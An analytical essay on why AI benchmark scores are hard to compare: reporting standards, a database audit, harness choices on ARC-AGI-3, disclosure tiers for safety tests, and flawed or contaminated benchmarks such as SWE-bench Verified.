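The reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards and the STREAM standard set different minimums for what a tester should disclose, and neither is enough to re-run a test reliably. A multiple-choice result reported with a temperature and a token limit but no prompt passes the Evaluation Cards check but would fail STREAM's elicitation criterion. A report that lists its prompts, tools and harness but omits the token limit could earn half a point from STREAM and still fail the Evaluation Cards check.

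The people who run the site seem to agree. In *How to use Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition asks developers for roughly the same settings as the June audit, but on another page it also asks for the reasoning budget, the harness version, how the harness handles long contexts, the exact test set and the number of attempts. These additional details are much closer to the differences that change scores in practice. The share of results with something missing would almost certainly be higher if they were judged against the longer list.

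### The audit and its denominators

The June audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. Its main findings sound like statements about the same set of results, but each has a different denominator:

| Finding | Denominator |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a re-run | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path |
| Developers filled in 0.0% of the basic settings on average, third parties 16.6% | 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both |
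| 98.2% had only one reporter | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| 51.9% (94) differed by more than the 5% threshold | 181 groups of scores for one model and metric from several organisations |

The 96.5% amounts to 48,698 combinations of model and metric path. There are more results than combinations because several results can share one. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, every record lacked the plan and the limits of the evaluation.

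The comparison between developers and third parties uses only cases where both tested the same model on the same benchmark. This is sensible, because the two groups might otherwise differ simply in what they choose to test. The third parties' 16.6% is still poor. They would get about that figure if they had recorded both basic settings for 30 of the 180 pairs and neither for the rest.

Only about 900 model-benchmark pairs had more than one reporter, so an outsider who doubts a published score can seldom look up a second one. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Readers most need independent results for agent benchmarks, because harnesses and budgets make the most difference there.

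The divergence finding is the easiest to misread, because the audit gives another figure that seems to contradict it. Of the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters, only 7.2%, or about 65, had a divergence above the threshold. These pairs can contain 94 divergent groups because one pair may include several splits or metrics.

The 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairs, so in more than 700 of the 900 pairs the audit apparently found no scores from different organisations that it could match. The 7.2% figure counts those pairs as if the organisations had agreed. The 51.9% figure better measures how often organisations disagree when their scores can be matched, but it is based on far fewer cases.

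### Does a blank field mean a secretive developer?

A blank in the database can mean that a developer never published a setting, or that nobody copied the setting from the developer's document. Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude many older results. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of three popular harnesses, and such logs often contain settings. A score copied from a table in a company's announcement would lack those settings, even if a footnote or appendix gave them.

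This could explain much of the contrast between 0.0% and 16.6%. Third parties are more likely to contribute logs, and developers' scores probably come mostly from documents. Exactly 0.0% across 180 pairs also looks more like a gap in data collection than a habit shared by every developer. To find out, someone would have to search the developer's original documents by hand for each pair.

Anthropic and OpenAI often state the reasoning effort and the number of trials, as the previous section described, but the June check did not count either. It required developers to state the temperature, which some reasoning models do not let users change. A company could therefore disclose the settings that most affected its score and still have its result marked as impossible to reproduce.

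The finding is still worth taking seriously. Reed and colleagues read the original reports, so missing database entries cannot explain their results, and they found that none of the three gave even a minimal account of elicitation methods. The two audits have different weaknesses, but both suggest that developers generally disclose too little for others to repeat their tests, though not that they disclose nothing.

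The audit's figure for completeness deserves less weight. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. Most of the fields come from cards that another program generates automatically. Among the benchmarks on which testers had reported GPT-5's results, those with a card scored 93% and the others 11%. Only 211 of all 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median is low mainly because the program had not yet reached the rest.

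The threshold for divergence has a different problem, because it ignores chance. In Miller's example from the first section, a model's probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. If two testers each run that model once on the same 164 items under identical conditions, their scores will differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time. With 500 items this happens about 5% of the time, and with 10,000 items practically never.

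The fixed threshold has the opposite problem on large benchmarks. A two-point gap between two scores on the same 10,000 items would be strong evidence that the test conditions differed, but the site would not flag it. A better rule would compare the gap with its standard error, which requires knowing the number of items and trials. The size of the gap would still matter, because a statistically significant difference can be too small to be important.

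Chance cannot explain the largest disagreements. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a difference of 71 problems out of 500. Either the tests differed considerably or the database listed different things under the same name.

Testers write the names of models and benchmarks in many ways, so software has to match the names that refer to the same thing. When Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 by hand, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. Wrongly merging two benchmarks can create a false disagreement, and treating one benchmark as two can hide a real disagreement and inflate the share of results that appear to have a single reporter.

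One of the audit's examples may involve such an error. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the site lists two organisations' scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% and 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from about 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the organisations may have tested models of very different sizes.

For these reasons, the 51.9% is best read as a reason for caution about the scores in the database, not as an estimate of how often two competent testers would disagree. The 181 groups are also not a random sample of published results.

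### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible. It says they should at least report a test's purpose and method, the model and settings used, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. But it advises them to withhold hazardous test material, findings that would help people get around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data.

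When test questions contain hazardous material, evaluators can describe how they made and checked the questions, and perhaps publish harmless imitations. This is a fairly good substitute for publishing the questions themselves, because readers learn what kind of test it was without learning how to make a weapon.

The risk of contamination is harder to reconcile with openness. If outsiders can download every question, so can developers, and the questions may end up in the next models' training data. ISED recommends keeping some of the questions private and using them as a control. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones has probably been trained on the public ones.

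The guidance does not specify how many questions to withhold, but argues that only a large proportion would reduce the risk substantially, partly because developers can generate imitations of the public questions and train on those. Withholding questions also makes it harder for outsiders to check reported scores. If only 100 questions of a 500-question benchmark are public, a score of 70% on those questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 points on the full set. An outsider who repeats the test on the public questions could therefore detect only a large error in a developer's reported score.

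The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives the industry's view. The Forum is an association of leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It sorts information from biological safety tests by who should receive it:

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, models tested, general method, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
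| 2 | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, in-depth methods, detailed analysis, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | The developer and others with a direct need | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

The tiers keep elicitation techniques from the public, although these techniques are among the main reasons one model gets different scores from different testers. The Frontier Model Forum says that many experts wanted to make them public but that it found no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests that developers might publish general principles or the hours they spent on elicitation. But if two companies each report 200 hours, readers still do not know whether the two models had similar tools, prompts or token limits.

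How much the public sees can also depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the tiers allow researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts consulted by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the public has to rely on that claim. Withholding these details when a model is dangerous is sensible for safety, but it means that outsiders comparing companies may have the least evidence about the most capable models.

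Security is a weak justification for most of the omissions that the two audits found. Reporting a confidence interval, the number of runs or a human score from a published paper would not help anyone make a weapon. The Forum puts a redacted example question in the public tier, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included one. The biological argument also has little bearing on tests of mathematics or software repair, where developers may withhold their elicitation methods because they consider them commercially valuable.

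STREAM's solution is to have an independent body see the details and vouch for them. This can reassure readers that a company made a serious effort to elicit its model's abilities, but it does less to help them compare results. If one institute approves OpenAI's methods and another approves Google's, the methods may both be excellent and still differ. To judge whether the two results are comparable, the same institute would have to see both sets of methods and say how they differed.

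### Well-documented scores that still cannot be compared

Full disclosure would let outsiders reject many unsound comparisons, but it would not supply sound ones. Batzner and colleagues mention that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on the knowledge test MMLU. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses. Suppose another model scores 58% with a third harness. A reader who knows all three harnesses knows not to rank the models on these numbers, but still cannot tell which model is better.

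Developers could help by reporting results under several conditions, as one of STREAM's performance criteria asks. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues show a model that scores 47.3% with its standard set-up, 52.6% with extra software support, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the testers count its best result from five runs. If a rival published only a score with similar software support and the standard budget, readers could compare it with the 52.6%. This works only if the two companies share at least one set of conditions, which a reporting standard doesn't require.

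Publishing the result on every item would let outsiders make paired comparisons and look for items with faulty scoring. Every Eval Ever accepts these results but doesn't require them. Even with these results, outsiders could not work out how a model would have done with a different harness.

Reporting standards also do little to stop developers from leaving out tests. STREAM grades only the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could raise its average grade by dropping the test it had documented worst. Evaluation Cards shows an empty cell where a developer has published no score. A reader who notices the empty cell still can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

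A complete record can also be false. Evaluation Cards marks results as "verified" when an organisation uploads them through its own account. The mark indicates who submitted a score, but a hurried reader could easily assume that someone had checked the score. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues foresee a similar misuse of the completeness signal, where developers present thorough paperwork as proof of a rigorous test. They decided against letter grades and pass marks partly for this reason.

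## Should every system be tested with the same set-up?

When two developers have used different harnesses, running both models again with the same one makes the gap between the scores much easier to attribute to the models, because different tools, prompts or retries can no longer explain it. But in an unfamiliar harness, a model may fail tasks that it completes for customers every day.

The alternative is to give each model the harness that suits it best. This brings out more of each model's ability, but it compares whole systems rather than models alone. A reader who sees that company A's system beats company B's can't tell whether A has the better model or the better software around it. The right method depends on what the reader wants to know. In 2026, a dispute over one benchmark showed how much the choice can matter.

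### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs to complete a level with the median for people who completed the same level. The benchmark's maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, runs the official tests itself. It says it does this because developers and other testers often choose different data and prompts.

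Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, with no extra tools. The model has to use visible notes to remember anything.

OpenAI objected to this harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use compaction. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

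ARC Prize now also uses an adapted harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The 100% score is evidence that Astra can get full marks on these games when it has OpenAI's memory features. This is the relevant figure for someone who uses Astra in ChatGPT, and for a regulator who wants to know whether the model has the ability at all. The 70.3% score can be used to compare Astra with other models when they all have the same minimal interface. Software companies can also learn from it that Astra may do much worse in a product that discards its reasoning between requests.

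The choice of harness changes which company is ahead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same model at 97.7%, presumably with the adapted harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% | 18.7 points |

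Claude leads by 8.7 points in one column and Astra leads by 2.3 in the other. The order changed, so the adapted harness did not add the same number of points to both models. Scores from a common harness therefore reflect both the model and how well the harness suits it. The adapted scores are also so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the two systems, especially as ARC Prize runs each test only once.

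The effect of the harness is not constant even for a single model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
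| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapted one. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again every time, and extra effort helps it do so. The reason the model did worse with low effort than with none is less clear. Whatever the reasons, a reader who knows only the standard score can't estimate the adapted score by adding a fixed number of points.

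### What current guidance recommends

In January 2026 NIST published *AI 800-2*, a draft of voluntary guidance for organisations that run automated benchmarks. The draft includes comparability among its principles for designing a test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the others as external validity (how well test conditions match real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict. For example, optimising each model's performance usually means giving models different prompts or tools, which makes their results less comparable. The document was apparently still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cited it in its own guidance.

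The International Network's rule resolves part of the conflict by keeping marking the same while letting prompts vary with the purpose of the test. If a prompt happens to confuse one model, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt. A tester measuring the model's best performance should therefore change the prompt, while a tester studying how models respond to that particular prompt should keep it fixed.

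This advice is sensible but doesn't settle the hardest cases. Harnesses matter most for agents, which the Network's document leaves out of its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of the Network's discussions in 2025, lists the testing of whole AI systems, rather than models, among the questions members had not settled.

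OpenAI's playbook from May 2026 covers agents and is more specific. OpenAI asks evaluators to decide what claim they want to support before they choose a harness. Apart from tests of safeguards, which need a set-up that imitates a determined attacker, it distinguishes two kinds of claim:

| | Strong elicitation | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This system can do a certain kind of task | System A does better than system B in a shared set-up |
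| Harness | The strongest that a capable user would reasonably use | One shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| Budget | What a capable user would reasonably spend | The same for every system |
| Evidence to report | Why the set-up is realistic, how the testers tuned it, and what it cost | The shared tasks, tools, scoring and budget, and known limitations |

In these terms, Astra's 100% comes from strong elicitation and its 70.3% from a controlled comparison. OpenAI accepts that testers may also want to compare systems, each with its own optimised set-up, but asks them to label the result as a comparison of systems.

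Testing every model with the same few harnesses is a good compromise when testers have the resources. If they use three harnesses and publish all three scores, a model that scores badly with one unfamiliar harness can still score well with the other two, and readers can see whether the ranking holds in all three. If testers publish only each model's best score, they should at least test every model with the same number of harnesses.

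A comparison can easily fall between the two categories, as OpenAI's own announcements show. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model took over.

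The settings and the sets of tasks differed, so this was not a controlled comparison. The claim about cost depends especially on the settings. If Fable does nearly as well at a lower setting, much of the price difference comes from running it at maximum effort.

### Tuning a set-up without inflating the score

A tester who tries twenty prompts on a benchmark and reports the best result will usually overstate the model's ability, because some of the twenty will do well by luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate groups:

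- two to five items for looking closely at how the model behaves;
- typically 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings;
- typically 20–30% for the final score, which testers should not look at until they have finished tuning.

This procedure removes the bias but leaves fewer items for the final score. On a 500-item benchmark, 20–30% is 100 to 150 items. For two models that score about 70%, an unpaired comparison on all 500 items can distinguish a gap of about 6 points from chance at the usual 95% level. With 150 items the gap has to be about 10 points, and with 100 items about 13. The Network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that a large benchmark doesn't need to set aside so much for tuning. On a small benchmark, though, tuning may make the comparison fairer to each model but leave it too imprecise to rank them.

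Separating the items also doesn't ensure that every model gets the same amount of tuning. A developer could spend three months improving the harness for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, and still follow the procedure exactly. The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Outsiders could see the imbalance if they had those records for both models, but they usually see only the final scores.

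Testers can make a common set-up fairer, without tuning it to each model, by giving every model the same ten wordings of each prompt and reporting the average and the spread. An unlucky wording then matters much less than it would with a single fixed prompt, which might suit one model by accident. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on benchmarks more than 500 times in total, and found that agents may fail when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. They want NIST to make reliability, which includes this kind of robustness, a fifth design principle. They also recommend repeating every task, and ran each one five times themselves.

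### Common set-ups in practice

METR's time-horizon measurements are probably the best-known example of a common set-up for agents. According to OpenAI, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting method for all the models in a batch of estimates. It runs the models with a few reusable harnesses, including Triframe and ReAct, rather than building a new one for each model.

A common set-up can't stay the same forever, because tasks become too easy and software goes out of date. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, for example, METR replaced its old testing software, Vivaria, with a framework called Inspect, and re-tested earlier models.

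When evaluators change their set-up, they need to re-test an older model to tell how much of a new model's apparent improvement comes from the change. Suppose the older model had a time horizon of 4 hours in the old set-up, and the new model has one of 10 hours in the new set-up. The horizon seems to have grown two and a half times. If the older model reaches 5 hours in the new set-up, the real improvement is only a doubling, and the rest came from the change in the test. Evaluators can re-test the older model only while it is still available, which gives them a reason to do it as soon as they change anything important.

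Independent testers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis apply the same idea across companies. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) does so for agents and also compares harnesses. OpenAI points out that switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the scores and the costs on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The differences of 36 to 80 points on ARC-AGI-3 are much larger than those Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified, probably because forgetting earlier reasoning is a severe disadvantage in a game that a system has to learn as it plays.

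Even an independent tester has to make choices that can decide the ranking. On Artificial Analysis's overall index in November, Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum effort setting, but Mowshowitz notes that the leading models were tied at the next setting down. Giving every model the "same" effort setting doesn't solve this, since each company decides how much reasoning "max" or "high" allows. A limit on tokens or money is easier to apply equally, but it can still favour some models, as the UK AISI's tests with larger budgets suggest. It is therefore better to report scores at several budgets than at just one.

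### Publishing both a standard and a company-specific score

After the dispute with OpenAI, ARC Prize promised to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and to label each one. This is a good example for other benchmarks. Readers can use the standard scores to compare models and the company-specific scores to compare systems. The difference between a model's two scores also shows how much the model depends on its developer's software.

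Testing a few leading models with both harnesses is expensive but not prohibitively so. At retail prices, ARC Prize's six runs of GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness cost about $240,000, and the six with the adapted harness cost about $118,000, adding about half to the bill. The adapted runs cost less because the model used far fewer tokens when it could remember its reasoning. Running only the maximum setting would have cost about $43,000 for both scores.

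These sums are still a problem for small organisations. ARC Prize's stated limit is $10,000 per run, which all twelve runs exceeded, and it says it can't afford to test every model. However, testing each model twice, once with a standard harness and once with its company's own, costs much less than testing every model with every harness. If five companies each have one model and one harness, the first approach takes ten runs and the second takes 25.

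A bigger risk is that people will quote only the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% to declare that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. ARC Prize had published the lower score of 62.7% on the same day and said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

ARC Prize's own results table can cause the same confusion. It gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, so GPT-5.6 appears at 7.8% and GPT-6, less than two months later, at almost 100%. Of that roughly 92-point difference, about 37 points come from the change of harness. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement is about 55 points, which is still remarkable. Reporting scores from two harnesses helps only if both scores appear wherever the result is given, or if each column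 of a table uses a single harness.

No choice of standard harness is entirely neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. ARC Prize replied that its standard approach leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. If the interface did suit one company's models better, using it for every model would not have made the test fair. OpenAI's suggestion of Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding tests has a similar weakness. The software is open source, but OpenAI develops it and trains its own models to work with it.

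The maker of a benchmark is usually a better choice than a developer whose models are in the comparison. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and names its donors, who include AI companies. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing its models. Three outside academics review the testing policy, though not individual results. These rules reduce the risk of favouritism, but they don't settle which features a standard harness should have.

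Testers could reasonably add a feature, such as retained reasoning or compaction, to the standard harness once all the leading developers offer some version of it. They would then give the harness a new version number and re-test older models, as METR did. ARC Prize has a principled reason to resist this rule, because it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the minimal interface. The lack of memory features is therefore part of its test. But this argument has little force for most benchmarks, which are meant to predict how useful a model will be in practice.

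The company-specific score needs limits too, because a company could otherwise keep adding software until the harness handled much of the task. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. The model built different tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human players had no such help. Its adapted harness allows a developer's memory features but not code execution.

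Governments could choose standard harnesses, but there is little sign that the United States will do so soon. In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Tailored tests may be more useful to the organisations that run them, but their results will be harder to compare with anyone else's.

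## When does a benchmark fail to carry a shared meaning even if everyone runs it alike?

If every developer ran SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, with the same tasks, harness, budget, number of trials and scoring rule, differences between the scores would come only from the models and from chance. Readers could still misunderstand the scores. A model might score higher because it is better at repairing software, or because it guessed the name of a function that the task never mentions or reproduced a fix from its training data. Its changes might also pass every test but be so badly written that the project's maintainers would reject them. Researchers have documented all of these problems on SWE-bench Verified, and similar ones on other benchmarks.

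### What is the test supposed to measure?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims about what the benchmarks measure. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by an AI model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the experts recorded the ability it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the claims its makers made about the results.

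Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but the experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term. If one model refuses all questions about drug overdoses and another explains the safe dose, people will disagree about which is more harmless. The benchmark's scoring rule uses one definition, and a reader who has the other in mind will misread the result.

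A single score can also combine several abilities, and 61.2% of the definitions included more than one. Suppose a benchmark of "agentic ability" averages a test of understanding what users want and a test of producing correctly formatted output. A model that scores 90% on one test and 50% on the other gets the same overall score as a model that scores 70% on both, but few customers would consider the two models interchangeable. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately.

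Some benchmarks also test skills that their makers did not mean to measure. About a fifth required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model could lose marks for formatting on a test meant to measure reasoning. The choice of items can also make a test too easy. The AIME, a school mathematics contest, uses numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so a high score does not show that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

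These percentages describe the research literature better than they describe the tables that companies publish, because the review counts a benchmark that nobody used after its publication as much as one that appears in every product launch. The experts' judgements were also difficult. Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. On a question with three possible answers, this means agreeing about 68% of the time. The 47.8% is therefore a rough figure, but it would have to be very wrong for contested definitions to be rare.

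### Broken tests and remembered answers

Software repair is more clearly defined than harmlessness, but a benchmark for it can still contain bad items. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws.

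In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too strict. For example, the tests for one task from the Python tool Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things not requested in the description. The human fix for one task in SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three problems. The tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

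If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not show how many of the other 362 tasks had tests lenient enough to accept a wrong solution.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without using memorized information,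 but memorization on this many tasks could account for half a year of apparent progress.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its solution when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 was given the correct fixes and could have revealed hints, but OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

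The examples are convincing evidence that all three companies' models had seen some of the tasks. But readers can't work out from them how much to subtract from each company's score, because OpenAI didn't report each model's contamination rate. Two equally capable models could score differently just because one had seen more of the answers. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

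OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's audit of these tasks, a review led by AI agents found 27.4% of them broken, and human engineers found 34.1%. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, while others require the model to guess or know something the description leaves out. A ten-point lead near the top of this benchmark could therefore come entirely from tasks that do not measure repair skill properly.

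Question-and-answer benchmarks have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. The official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them, so a model that got the physics right would lose marks. The reviewers chose questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere in the exam.

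According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's makers have prepared a corrected version for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score beyond which errors in the answer key block further progress. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so scores on the two versions will not be comparable.

### Averages that hide unreliable systems

A model with an average score of 90% might always succeed on nine tenths of the items and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 90% chance of success on every item. The first kind of model is easier to use because customers can learn which tasks not to give it.

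*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between answering correctly on a single try and answering correctly consistently, using questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and variants, the same five scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

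The 85.8% does not estimate how often these models can be trusted with everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. This selection favours questions that expose known weaknesses, and may exaggerate the drop from the single-try score because a question qualified even if a model got it wrong only once in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so people who use the models only for text would see fewer mistakes. The models are also improving quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress in the six months before the launch.

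The results of another November benchmark show how an average can conceal a difference that matters to users. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images. Twelve models answered 226 questions three times each. Three of them had practically the same average score:

| Model | Average score | Right in all three runs | Right in at least one run |
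|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 72.6% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68.1% | 89.8% |

GPT-6 Astra failed 34 questions every time and gave mixed results on 18. DeepSeek Flash failed 23 every time and gave mixed results on 49. A user who cannot check the answers would prefer Astra, but one who can easily recognise a correct answer and try again might do better with DeepSeek. The nine-point gap between them in the third column is just large enough to rule out chance in an unpaired comparison. The five-point gap in the last column is not, so DeepSeek's advantage there is less certain.

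For agents, a score can also leave out harm done on the way to a correct result. *ShellBench* (2026) is a benchmark of everyday tasks that involve emails, calendars, bills and phishing attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Across all the models, about a tenth of the attempts that reached the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents had to notice a confidential bank token and conceal it. If only the result were scored, an agent that exposed the token would still get full marks.

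*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for measuring reliability separately from capability, since a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. It proposes measuring consistency, robustness, whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. Developers could report consistency with little extra work, because many already run several trials and would only have to publish how often the model succeeded in all of them.

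### Would the maintainer accept the change?

A software customer who reads that a model solves 60% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified may expect it to handle 60% of the problems in a real project. METR (2026) tested this assumption. Four active maintainers of three projects from the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, as they would review a contribution to their own software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

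Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% rate would become 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged.

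Many rejections were about code quality, such as poor style or a failure to follow the project's conventions. In other cases, the change broke other code or did not fix the original problem, even though it passed all the tests. OpenAI's audit of failed tasks could not detect these wrong solutions.

METR's results on overly strict tests seem to conflict with OpenAI's. The maintainers also looked at some changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. But OpenAI had deliberately picked the tasks that were hardest for models, and its reviewers judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers checked whether the tests had done so. The sample is also too small to settle the matter, because 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

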